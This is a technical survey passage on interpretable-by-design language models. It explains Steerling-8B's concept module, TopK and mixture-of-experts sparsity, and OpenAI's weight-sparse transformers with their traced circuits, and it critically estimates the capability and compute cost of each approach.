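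Nearly 135,000 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions have to overlap, so it is hard to see how the module could avoid superposition by construction, as Madsen and colleagues write that it does. But the module stores each direction in the model as a parameter, so researchers don't have to search for the directions afterwards, as they do when they fit an SAE to estimate them.

The module can explain only part of the model's computation because it receives *h* after the transformer has finished running. If Steerling completed the earlier prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the module could list concepts that raised the logit for "Austin". It couldn't show whether the model had first identified the state as Texas, the kind of intermediate step that attribution graphs are meant to recover. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying that their claims cover only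 specific kinds of attribution, not every neuron or attention head.

### Why Steerling is a diffusion model

Steerling is a diffusion language model, whereas most language models write one token after another. In training, a mask token replaces some of the text and the model learns to restore the original. To generate text, it starts with a block of 64 masks and fills them in, in any order, using the earlier blocks and the tokens already filled in. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because the mask gives the model a learned way to represent a missing word. A user who wants to know how much a word in the prompt mattered can compare it with a mask, which has no trained equivalent in an ordinary model. Concepts also tend to span several tokens, and a diffusion model can predict several positions together and choose where in the block to express a concept. The concept module doesn't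 depend on diffusion, and the team has also attached it to ordinary next-token models.

### The four losses

Steerling's training minimises the sum of four losses, which had equal weight in pretraining. The language-modelling loss penalises errors in restoring the masked tokens. It is the usual diffusion loss, except that the predictions come from the module's output.

The concept loss trains the activations to match the Atlas labels. This is awkward because the labels apply to whole chunks, while the model computes an activation for each token. Madsen and colleagues combine the activations of concept *c* across the chunk's masked tokens with a formula known as OR-aggregation:

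*k*<sub>*c*</sub><sup>chunk</sup> = 1 − ∏<sub>*t*</sub> (1 − *k*<sub>*c*,*t*</sub>)

If the activations are independent probabilities, the product is the chance that the concept appears at none of these tokens, and 1 minus the product is the chance that it appears at least once. For example, three masked tokens with activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The loss is then −log(0.64) if the chunk has the label and −log(0.36) if it doesn't.

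One token with a high activation is enough to satisfy a label, which suits labels that don't mark where in the chunk a concept appears. But many weak activations can also satisfy it. If 75 masked tokens each have an activation of 0.02, the formula gives 0.78, even though the model hasn't located the concept at any one token. The loss also treats every concept without a label as absent, so if the annotator misses a concept that is present, training pushes the model to miss it too.

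The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to represent what the named concepts leave out. It penalises the squared distance between *û* and *h* − *k̂*<sup>GT</sup>, where *k̂*<sup>GT</sup> (for "ground truth") is the ideal known part, the sum of the embeddings of the text's labelled concepts. If the known and unknown parts matched their targets, the residual would be zero.

The independence loss penalises covariance between the known and unknown parts across the masked tokens of a training batch, which discourages the unknown part from duplicating the known part. Madsen and colleagues use this linear measure because the parts of a logit add up. But two quantities can have zero covariance and still depend on each other, so the loss doesn't rule out every kind of duplication.

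The reconstruction and independence losses update only the network and embeddings that produce the unknown part. Only the concept loss and the language-modelling loss can train the transformer to produce vectors that the named concepts can describe.

### Teacher forcing and the training schedule

Early in training, the activations are poor guesses. If the output head had to rely on them, it would learn from bad inputs, and the language-modelling loss could push extra information into the concepts. Koh and colleagues avoided this by always giving the second step of their model the true concepts. Steerling's training does this only part of the time, replacing *k̂* with *k̂*<sup>GT</sup> with a set probability, a practice called teacher forcing. Unknown concepts have no labels, so their replacement is *h* − *k̂*<sup>GT</sup>. When both replacements happen, as they always do at the start of training,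 they add up to *h*, and the output head receives the same input as in an ordinary model.

Steerling went through pretraining and then a shorter stage called mid-training, with different settings for the module.

| Setting | Pretraining | Mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 1.2 trillion tokens | 150 billion tokens |
| Chance of replacing the known part | 100%, falling to 50% | 50%, falling to 0% |
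| Chance of replacing the unknown part | 100%, falling to 50% | 0% |
| Residual dropout | 10% | 30% |
| Known concepts used per token | 16 | 32 |
| Unknown concepts used per token | no limit listed | 128 |

Teacher forcing has to end eventually because nobody supplies concept labels when the model is in use. Ending it too early seems to weaken the link between concepts and their names. In a test on the smaller model, the team let the chance of replacing the known part fall to zero during pretraining. The model was no less capable, but a language model rated the match between concepts' names and the tokens those concepts promote at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when the chance stayed at 50%.

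Residual dropout randomly blanks out part of the residual *ε* during training, so that the output head learns not to depend on it. The higher rate in mid-training makes the output head rely more on the concepts. After training, dropout stops and the output head receives the whole residual. The mid-training independence loss has a second term, which discourages the residual from duplicating the known part.

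In mid-training, the module also began to keep only the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active unknown ones at each token. This makes the explanation of a logit much shorter, with at most 160 concept contributions plus the residual. Madsen and colleagues present this as a cut from thousands of concepts, but their published pretraining settings already list a limit of 16 known concepts, so it isn't clear how many the module used before. The cut doesn't remove information from the prediction, because the residual contains whatever the selected concepts leave over, including the contributions of the dropped concepts.

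After mid-training, the team fine-tuned a version of the model to follow instructions. They kept the same dropout rate and limits on concepts, and used no teacher forcing.

### Tracing and steering an output

To find out which concepts contributed to a passage Steerling has written, a user can add up each concept's share of the logits over the tokens in a chunk:

Γ<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *k*<sub>*i*,*t*</sub> (*K*<sub>*i*</sub> · *W*<sub>*y*<sub>*t*</sub></sub>)

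Here *y*<sub>*t*</sub> is the token the model produced at position *t*. Ranking the concepts by Γ shows which ones raised the logits of the chosen tokens most. The user can compute the same sum for unknown concepts and for the residual to see how much of the output comes from unnamed components.

Steerling offers two other kinds of attribution. One estimates how much each word of the prompt mattered by measuring how the output changes between a mask and the real word. The other retrieves training chunks that resemble the output. Madsen and colleagues stress that this resemblance doesn't establish that the chunks caused the output. The stored vectors for the training text come from a different model, so another trained network has to translate Steerling's vectors before the search.

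A user can also steer the model towards a concept while it writes. Steering takes the concept's embedding, scales it to unit length to get a direction *e*<sub>*c*</sub>, and adds it to the vector at every masked position, from a chosen layer onwards:

*h*<sup>(*l*)</sup> ← *h*<sup>(*l*)</sup> + *γe*<sub>*c*</sub>

The strength *γ* differs between concepts because some directions affect the logits more than others. The developers choose each concept's *γ* so that the largest change its direction can make to any logit through the output head meets a common target. If one unit of a direction can raise a logit by at most 0.5 and the target is 5, *γ* is 10.

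Other steering methods have to estimate a direction from a finished model's activations. Madsen and colleagues argue that *K*<sub>*c*</sub> is better suited to steering because the model already uses it to make predictions. But the model uses it only in the concept module, after the last layer, while steering adds it inside the transformer. Pretraining never included such additions, and the pretrained model did not respond to them reliably.

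The team therefore trained the model to respond to steering. Near the start of mid-training, they inserted four short phases that used about 400 million tokens of text, labelled token by token. During these phases, they added a concept's direction at the positions labelled with that concept. One extra loss, −log *k*<sub>*c*,*t*</sub>, rewarded the module for activating the concept there. Another rewarded the model for giving more probability to tokens that are unusually common in text about the concept. Steerling therefore responds to steering partly because of this extra training, not only because it has a concept module.

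To steer away from a concept, the user adds its direction with a negative sign and also lowers the logits of the tokens it promotes:

*ℓ*<sub>*v*</sub> → *ℓ*<sub>*v*</sub> − *s* · max(0, *e*<sub>*c*</sub> · *W*<sub>*v*</sub>)

Here *v* is any token in the vocabulary and *s* is the strength of the suppression. Without the max, subtracting the concept would raise the logit of every token that points the opposite way. In a test without it, subtracting a concept for academic and commercial publishing promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". The max leaves those tokens' logits unchanged. But the correction is based on the concept's own direction, so it can miss anything about the same subject that the model expresses through other concepts or the residual.

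## How does a language model built on enforced sparsity work?

Developers of some interpretable-by-design models limit how many units can be active at once, or how many connections each unit can have, and train the model on ordinary text without a library of named concepts. They hope each unit will come to represent one property. They don't specify these properties, so researchers still have to name the units after training, as they do with SAE features. But the units are part of the model itself, so researchers don't need a second network to reconstruct its activations.

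### Sparse activations

In an ordinary transformer, nothing ties a feature to a particular coordinate of the residual stream. Rotating every vector in the stream and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's outputs essentially the same. Training can therefore spread a property over hundreds of coordinates without increasing the loss.

Enforced sparsity lets each layer of a language model pass on only a few nonzero values. *TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) applies the TopK rule from SAEs inside the transformer's own layers, so that each passes on only its *k* largest values. With *k* set to 64 in models with 1,024 or 2,048 coordinates, about 6% or 3% of the units, respectively, are active on any token. A layer can't pass on a property spread over hundreds of coordinates intact, which pushes training to represent it with a few.

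The models follow the design of Meta's Llama and have 8 to 24 layers. The team trained them on 20 billion tokens of educational web text. They left the last two layers dense because applying the sparsity rule there made predictions worse. They also phased the rule in by shrinking the values outside the top 64 to zero over the first 20% of training. Even so, the sparse models predict text less well than dense models of the same width and depth.

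Takahashi and colleagues wanted to avoid two problems with SAEs. If an SAE has no feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, researchers can't tell whether the SAE missed it or the model never represented it. And if they retrain the SAE from a different random start, they get different features. A TopK model has no separate SAE that could miss a concept, but a missing unit still doesn't prove that the concept is missing, since several units could represent it together. Units may often have to share concepts this way, because 2,048 units is a small dictionary compared with the 16,000 or more features in a typical Gemma Scope 2 SAE.

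Built-in units are also easier to follow during training than SAE features, because with SAEs researchers would have to train a new dictionary for each stage and then match the features across dictionaries. For example, the team found a unit for "work" at coordinate 894. During the first 1,000 of 20,000 training steps, it responded selectively to the word only in the lower layers, and later in nearly all layers.

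The team checked that the units are more specific by measuring the entropy of each unit's activity over the 32,000-token vocabulary, which is low when a unit responds to few tokens. Entropy averaged 6 to 7 in the sparse layers of the 24-layer models, compared with about 9.4 in the early layers of dense models. Assuming natural logarithms, that is like responding equally to between 400 and 1,100 tokens instead of about 12,000. But some of the drop follows from the sparsity rule itself, since a unit that is zero on most tokens can't respond to them.

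The steering examples are better evidence that individual units affect the model's output. When the developers raised the "work" unit at every position, the model continued "Once upon a time" with a passage about a huge power plant and its engines. Raising a "number" unit produced a string of number words with almost no grammar. But the developers chose units that already looked specific, labelled them by hand, and didn't report a success rate.

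### Codebooks and mixtures of small experts

In *Codebook Features* (2023), Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman had earlier tried a tighter restriction. They insert a codebook, a learned list of vectors called codes, after a model's attention heads or MLPs. At each token, the model finds the *k* codes whose directions are most similar to the activation and passes on their sum instead. Each code is either on or off, so it can't carry extra information in its strength. They start from a pretrained model and fine-tune all of it, because training only the codes worked much worse. To compare codes with known features, they trained a small transformer on sequences from a simulated machine with 100 states. Codes for particular states identified them with an average precision of 97.1%, while the best single neurons, matched for recall, averaged 70.5%. Swapping in another state's codes across the MLP layers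 moved the model's predictions towards that state. But the model in these tests could use only one code at each location, and just 64% of the transitions it generated were valid, compared with 97% for the model without codebooks. They also applied the method to two language models, with 21 million and 410 million parameters, and steered them towards particular topics by activating the matching codes.

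Another way to keep most units inactive is to divide a layer into modules. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP is split into smaller networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Developers mostly use this design to save compute. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, use it to make experts so small and numerous that each might cover a single subject. Storing 262,144 separate experts in every layer would take too much memory, so they assemble each one from two parts. In one version, expert (*i*, *j*) computes

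*E*<sub>*ij*</sub>(*x*) = *V*<sub>*j*</sub>σ(*U*<sub>*i*</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>*i*</sub>) + *c*<sub>*j*</sub>

Each expert combines one of 512 first parts with one of 512 second parts, which gives 512² = 262,144 experts, while the number of parameters grows only with the square root of the number of experts. In the developers' own tests, on models with up to 4.1 billion parameters, the better version averaged within about one percentage point of Llama-style models of similar size when given no worked examples. The developers also found experts that seem to specialise. One that they label "chemical compounds" responds most strongly to the "O" in "HClO", but also to the "F" in "Formula F2", which looks like a product name. Each expert shares one of its two parts with 1,022 others, so the experts are not independent. Gao, Meng and colleagues add in their survey of intrinsic methods that training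 so many experts can leave some underused.

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, treat a mixture-of-experts layer as one very wide MLP. Its hidden layer contains every expert's units, each multiplied by the router's weight for that expert, which is zero for most experts. To test whether width and sparsity make units more interpretable, they trained small models on records of chess games, where the position on the board is always known. For each property of the board, they measured how well the best single unit detected it, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with MLPs 16 times as wide as their input averaged 0.53, while an SAE added to a model with MLPs four times as wide as their input scored 0.45 with a similar total number of parameters. Sparser activations usually improved the score too, but the sparsest were not always the best. Their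 language model, MoE-X, therefore uses ReLU inside each expert and sends each token to the experts likely to have the fewest active units, which the router estimates from the experts' weights without running them. They report that MoE-X predicts text better than GPT-2, a model from 2019, and has more interpretable units than SAEs provide.

Some of this readability seems to appear without special design. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) compares neurons in mixture-of-experts models with those in dense models by testing how well a single neuron can detect a concept. In the mixture models, one neuron often did almost as well as a larger group, whereas dense models did much worse with only one. According to a summary of the study, which covered twelve models, the effect was clearer in models that use fewer experts at a time. The test shows that a neuron can separate a concept from the other examples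 used, but the neuron might still respond to unrelated text elsewhere.

A unit that is rarely active can still have thousands of incoming connections, so researchers may know what it responds to without being able to work out how the model computes that response. Sparse activity also doesn't stop a unit from serving two unrelated purposes, as Bricken and colleagues showed with their example of a single neuron and four features.

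### Training with almost all weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, limit the number of connections between neurons. According to the team's post introducing the work, neurons in a dense network connect to thousands of others, while each neuron in the models they trained at OpenAI has only a few dozen connections. Spreading a concept across many parts of the network uses up connections, so training favors keeping it in one place.

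Training begins with a dense network. After each update, the training procedure keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the others to zero. If a matrix contained the four weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7, and the rule kept two, it would become 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. The next update still covers all four, so a zeroed weight can return if it becomes larger in absolute value than one that was kept. The share of weights kept usually shrinks over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models it falls to about 1 in 1,000.

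The rule also applies to biases and to the vectors for the input tokens. The main exception is a dense table that stores how strongly each token predicts the next one. Its effect is easy to understand, and the rest of the model doesn't have to store common pairs. The team also keeps at least four nonzero weights for each neuron or attention channel (a single coordinate inside an attention head) so that neurons don't lose all their connections.

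The models also restrict activations, but much less severely than TopK language models do. About 1 in 4 values can be nonzero at each point where a component reads from the residual stream, computes or writes back. Some activation sparsity made the circuits simpler for a given level of capability, but too much worsened the trade-off between simplicity and capability.

All the models are small and trained only on Python. Most have 8 layers and can process 256 tokens at a time. The training data is 35 billion tokens of code generated by GPT-4 models, including 10 billion tokens of especially simple and repetitive code, which the team hoped would make circuits easier to find. Sparse training needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as training a dense model of comparable capability.

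### Pruning the model to one task

The team wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. In one task, it decides whether to end a string with a single or double quote. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because ".add" can follow a set and "+=" can follow a string.

For each task, researchers look for the smallest part of the model that can still do it, called a circuit. Each node in the circuit is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a component reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. Each edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

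Every node gets an on/off switch, and an optimiser adjusts the switches to reduce both the task loss and the number of nodes left on. When a node is off, its activation is fixed at its average over the training data, so the rest of the model receives a typical value instead of zero. The team usually takes the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Guessing between the two options would give 50% and a loss of 0.69. The switch settings are the same for every prompt in a task, so a circuit can describe a general method, whereas an attribution graph describes how a model handles one prompt.

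Gao, Rajaram and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that had a similar training loss. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller on average across the tasks. When the researchers removed a circuit and left everything else in place, the model became much worse at the task, so the rest of the model could not easily replace what the circuit did.

The 16-fold difference is weak evidence of how weight-sparse models compare with post-hoc methods, because the team pruned the dense model's raw neurons and channels, not features from an SAE or transcoder. It still suggests that sparse training makes the model's own parts easier to separate. Widening the models while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made them more capable and their circuits smaller, but the team has struggled to preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

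Even a small circuit can be hard to understand, so the team chose three that looked simple and spent about a day of one researcher's time studying each.

### Closing a string

The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It must detect the opening quote, classify it as single or double, and output the matching one.

Two neurons in the first MLP layer process the opening quote. One detects quotes and is positive for both single and double quotes. The other distinguishes between them by being positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.

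An attention head in a later layer then carries this information to the end of the string. Attention compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and copies values mainly from the tokens whose keys match best. In this circuit, the quote detector supplies the key and the other neuron supplies the value. The query is roughly constant, so the head attends to a quote whatever the current token is.

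Suppose the string is 20 tokens long, and the match between query and key is 8 at the opening quote and 0 elsewhere. The standard attention formula gives the opening quote *e*⁸ / (*e*⁸ + 19), or about 99% of the attention. If the value there is +1 for a double quote and −1 for a single quote, the head outputs roughly +0.99 or −0.99, which favours a closing double quote if positive and a closing single quote if negative.

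The circuit includes the query and key, unlike the attribution graph for "Aunt Sally", so researchers can see why the head attends to the quote.

The explanation is complete for this task, but the circuit uses only 9 of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel to the rest of the network. When the team checked the nodes on the whole training distribution, only some responded to a single thing. The team is optimistic that it could have understood this circuit without starting from a particular task.

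### Counting brackets and predicting a failure

In another task, the model has to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. The circuit takes an average instead of counting the open brackets, which would be the obvious method.

The vector for an opening bracket activates three coordinates of the residual stream, which together act as a bracket detector. An attention head in layer 2 gives nearly equal attention to every token, so it outputs the average of the detector over the text so far. The model uses this average to measure how deeply the list is nested. A second head, in layer 4, produces a strong output only when the average is high enough, which makes the model close two brackets.

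Suppose the detector is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two gives 0.2, so the model gets both right. After 40 tokens, the nested list gives only 0.05, and the model would wrongly close one bracket. An extra opening bracket in a comment before a flat list could cause the opposite error. With two opening brackets in 12 tokens, the average would be about 0.17, and the model would close two.

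The team found both kinds of error. An unmatched bracket in a comment caused the model to close a flat list twice, and making a nested list very long caused the unpruned model to close only one bracket. The second error closely followed the strength of the coordinate that stores the average. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than a circuit's performance on its original task, because the researchers used the explanation to predict where the model would fail on inputs unlike those in the task.

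Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists. They may use the same kind of average, in which case studying sparse models could reveal weaknesses in dense ones. But the team did not trace an equivalent circuit in the dense models, so they may fail for a different reason. The team has begun training sparse models alongside dense ones to connect the two more directly.

The bracket circuit is also harder to isolate than the string-closing one. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts the team left out of their description have another 1,217. The team removed some redundant components by hand and strengthened others to compensate. They warn that this step can hide superposition if researchers use it carelessly. They doubt they could have traced this circuit without examples of the task.

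They only partly explain the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value, and a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. The channels involved have 100 edges to the rest of the network. In this and other complex tasks, concepts can still be spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

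### Interpreting individual weights

Task circuits don't show what the same parts do on other text. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests individual weights over the full training distribution. It uses a language model to write a short description of when a weight matters, then checks the description on text not used to write it.

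The study applied this method to two weight-sparse transformers and two dense ones. It found 17–35% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models interpretable, compared with 5–9% in the dense models, so most nonzero weights failed the test even in the sparse models. The higher share in the sparse models supports the OpenAI team's view that sparse training makes a model easier to read, and this evidence doesn't depend on choosing simple tasks first. But the dense models have many more nonzero weights, so each one may have too small an effect to describe separately. The percentages also depend on how well the language model writes descriptions, since a weight may fail the test because its description is poor.

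## How much capability does each route cost?

Researchers can measure the capability tax as the extra loss at equal compute or the extra compute needed for equal loss. Neither measures how far an interpretable model is from the strongest models, because that gap also depends on the developer's budget. A design with a small tax can still be far behind if only a small company has used it.

### Converting loss into compute

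As developers spend more compute *C* on training, the loss *L* tends to fall along a curve that they can approximate with a power law:

*L* = *aC*<sup>−α</sup>

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs fitted an exponent α of 0.060 to their ordinary next-token models. If an interpretable model's loss is *r* times as high at the same compute, it needs about *r*<sup>1/α</sup> times the compute to catch up. A model with 3% higher loss therefore needs 1.03<sup>16.7</sup>, or about 1.6, times the compute. By the same formula, a model with 1% higher loss needs 1.2 times the compute and one with 10% higher loss needs 4.9 times, so closing a gap that looks minor on a graph of losses can take much more compute.

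The conversions below use this exponent unless the text gives another. They are rough, partly because the exponent comes from one company's models and data. Also, under the power law, loss can keep falling toward zero, but no model can reach zero loss on real text because text is partly unpredictable. Each further improvement takes more compute as a model approaches the lowest achievable loss, so the formula probably understates the compute required for very capable models.

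### Weight-sparse models

Weight-sparse transformers need by far the most compute of the built-in designs. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI say that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as comparable dense models, both to train and to run, which would make every query more expensive. With only a dense model's compute, a weight-sparse model would have a loss roughly 30–50% higher, although this estimate extrapolates the conversion from compute to loss a long way.

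A model with 999 of every 1,000 weights at zero still takes a lot of computing time because the remaining weights are scattered irregularly. AI chips get most of their speed from circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these circuits can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. A block of 128 by 128 weights from such a model would contain only about 16 nonzero ones, so the chip has to either multiply all 16,384 numbers or fetch the 16 individually and use its slower circuits.

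Gao and colleagues found that the slower circuits were more efficient when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. But training can't take full advantage of this, because to determine which weights to keep, the procedure calculates an update for every weight, including those at zero, by multiplying two dense matrices. The optimiser also stores running averages for every weight, and training suffered when the team kept only the most important averages. Moving gradually from a dense network to a sparse one adds further computation.

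Nvidia's chips have a faster mode for matrices with at least two zeros in every group of four, but it at most doubles the speed, and the team usually gained less. Better software could remove some of the remaining inefficiency. Custom hardware would still be at a disadvantage to dense chips, because each scattered weight needs its own route from memory to an arithmetic circuit, and the wiring takes up space that a dense chip can use for arithmetic. Gao and colleagues conclude that training an interpretable frontier model from scratch with their method will be infeasible.

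They would like to build a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOPs (arithmetic operations), according to OpenAI's paper on the model. At 100 to 1,000 times that amount, a weight-sparse equivalent would need 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Meta reported 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> for the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, so even this more modest goal would take about as much compute as a flagship model, or more, unless the method becomes much more efficient. Training on more text lowered the loss in the team's experiments but generally made the circuits larger, so it isn't a simple solution either.

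### TopK models

Limiting a model's activations reduces its capability much less than limiting its weights does. Takahashi and colleagues compared the perplexity of their TopK models on held-out text with that of dense models trained on the same data. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 12 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

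| Layers | Dense, width 1,024 | TopK, width 1,024 | TopK, width 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.67 | 16.13 | 12.32 |
| 16 | 12.67 | 15.25 | 11.77 |
| 24 | 11.76 | 14.96 | 11.63 |

At 24 layers and a width of 1,024, the TopK model's perplexity is 27% higher than the dense model's. This is a 10% increase in loss, which converts to nearly five times the compute. The same calculation gives about 1.8 times at 8 layers and 3.2 times at 16, and the models with a width of 2,048 follow almost the same pattern. This trend is a bad sign for larger models, which usually have many layers. The penalty may grow with depth because each extra TopK layer discards all but 64 values.

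Doubling the TopK model's width makes up for its higher perplexity. With 24 layers, the wider TopK model slightly outperforms the narrower dense one, and with fewer layers it is clearly better. Doubling the width quadruples the number of attention weights. To limit the increase, Takahashi and colleagues propose keeping the number of MLP neurons the same, so that the MLP weights only double. Matching a dense model's perplexity therefore takes two to four times as many weights per layer.

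The extra width doesn't restore everything the model loses. The wider TopK model matches the narrower dense one on perplexity but does far worse on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions where guessing scores about 25%. The 24-layer dense models score 56% at the smaller width and 64% at the larger, while the TopK models score 31% and 33%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, the wider dense model scores 37% and the wider TopK model scores 28%, again close to the 25% from guessing. Perplexity on Wikipedia text is 11.7 for the wider dense model and 22.0 for the wider TopK model.

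On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, the wider model's score falls from 30% to 21%. Scores on the other three benchmarks change by less than 4 points at 24 layers, and some improve. Takahashi and colleagues describe the differences at the larger width as just a few points and conclude that sparsity doesn't materially harm performance. Both claims are hard to reconcile with the 31-point drop on ARC-Easy.

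### Steerling's scaling study

Guide Labs claims that its concept module reduces capability much less. The evidence comes entirely from the company's own experiments, in which Madsen and colleagues compared next-token and diffusion models, each with and without the module. For each of these four families, they chose four compute budgets and trained four to six sizes of model at each budget, giving smaller models more text. They fitted a curve to the losses at each budget and took its lowest point as the best loss achievable with that budget. They then fitted a power law to each family's four lowest points. They conclude that the module increases the loss by a small amount that stays fixed as scale increases.

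A graph shows the gap as nearly parallel lines, but neither the announcement nor the scaling results include its size. The results list the fitted exponents without the constants needed to calculate the losses. A "small" gap could therefore mean quite different amounts of extra compute. A 1% gap would require 1.2 times the compute, and a 5% gap would require 2.3 times.

Adding the module also raises the exponent α from 0.060 to 0.070 for the next-token models and from 0.053 to 0.072 for the diffusion models. At face value, each tenfold increase in compute would narrow the gap by about 2% of the loss for next-token models and 4% for diffusion models, and the interpretable models would eventually overtake the ordinary ones.

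Madsen and colleagues suggest, more plausibly, that the smallest models' losses look unusually bad because the concept library is the same size in every model and so burdens the smallest ones most. The smallest transformer has 9.2 million parameters, and the concept module brings the total to 82.8 million. By their compute formula, the module also accounts for about two-thirds of that model's computation per token. In Steerling-8B, it accounts for about 4% of the parameters and 3% of the computation.

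It is hard to tell whether the capability loss grows with model size, because the module's share of the compute shrinks in larger models, which narrows the gap. If the pressure to use concepts did more harm in larger models, the shrinking overhead could hide it. Separating the two effects would require results from models large enough for the overhead to be negligible.

The budgets also cover a narrower range than the "three orders of magnitude" that Madsen and colleagues describe. They run from 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPs for ordinary models, a factor of 17, and from 10<sup>19</sup> to 3.09 × 10<sup>20</sup> for interpretable models, a factor of 31. The two designs can be compared directly only between 10<sup>19</sup> and about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPs. Steerling used 7.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOPs, 760 times the largest budget for an ordinary model.

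Each power law was fitted to only four points, so some of the estimates are unstable. The team also fitted a more flexible curve that includes a floor, the loss a model would approach with unlimited size and data. For next-token models, this floor is 1.86 without the module and 1.19 with it, and the 90% confidence intervals don't overlap. Both kinds of model predict the same text, so it is hard to see how a concept module could lower the floor that much. The overburdened small models have probably distorted the fit.

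The estimates of the best model size are inconsistent too. Adding the module makes the best size grow faster with compute for next-token models and more slowly for diffusion models. For the interpretable diffusion models, the tables give a growth exponent of 0.503, but a passage in an appendix gives 0.686. With 100 times the compute, the best model would be 10 times as large under the lower exponent and 24 times as large under the higher one.

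### What Steerling's final loss shows

The flexible curve for the interpretable diffusion models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, but the actual loss was 2.72, which is 0.11 nats higher (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). With that family's exponent of 0.072, closing this 4% gap would take about 1.8 times the compute, or more if the curve is flattening as the fit implies. Steerling was trained on a different mix of text from the small models and with a different masking schedule, so the module may not be responsible for the higher loss.

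This is fairly close for a prediction across a 250-fold increase in compute. The simple power law did much worse, predicting 2.25, a miss of 0.47 nats. The exponents that Madsen and colleagues cite for a small offset also come from this power law.

Even a perfect prediction would show only that interpretable models improve predictably, not how well an ordinary model would have done with the same training. The most direct comparison would be with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same text without the module, but neither the scaling study nor the benchmark comparison includes one. Steerling's pretraining took 320 of Nvidia's A100 chips about 21 days, or 161,000 chip-hours, and training that model would have taken nearly as many.

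Madsen and colleagues also checked whether larger models keep the capability tax low by becoming less interpretable, and found that they become more interpretable. All four of their measures improved with compute, including how accurately the module detected labelled concepts and how much of each prediction passed through it. The trends are noisy, and the fitted curves explain between 50% and 73% of the variation. Steerling performed as predicted on one measure, better than predicted on another and slightly worse on two.

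The small drop in capability also depends on the residual, which lets the model bypass its concepts. When the team trained a smaller model without it, loss was higher throughout training, and the HellaSwag score levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual. Guessing gives 25%, so removing the residual eliminated almost half of the model's advantage over guessing. A strict concept bottleneck would therefore reduce capability considerably more.

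### How Steerling compares with other models

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, science and mathematics. The table shows the average scores and the effect of leaving out GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems.

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling | Average | GSM8K | Average without GSM8K |
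|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 13.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 17.4 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 70.3 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 48.7 | 61.9 |

The other six models average 57.8, so Steerling is about 6 points behind despite using at most half as much compute as any of them. Madsen and colleagues say that Steerling beats the models trained with comparable compute. It does beat LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek, but LLaDA used about the same compute as those two and scores 10 points higher than Steerling. LLaDA is also the closest match in design, since it is a diffusion model without a concept module.

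Steerling leads LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek only because of GSM8K, and both are ahead without that benchmark. Its GSM8K score rose from 14% at the end of pretraining to 44% after mid-training on a mixture that included a large amount of maths text. This gain is stronger evidence about the choice of training data than about how much a concept module reduces capability.

Other choices lowered Steerling's scores. During pretraining, the team gradually hid more of the text from the model, usually more than half in the later stages. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. Mid-training raised it from 30% to 46%, but most of the other models scored above 60%. Teaching the model to respond to steering seems to have had little effect on capability, since benchmark scores barely changed when the team added that training to a short trial of mid-training.

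The other models' scores come from their developers' reports, so testing conditions may differ. More importantly, the models vary in data, compute and training method, so this comparison can't isolate how much the concept module reduces capability. The results do show that a model with a concept module can be useful at this size, which earlier work on concept-based designs had not shown.

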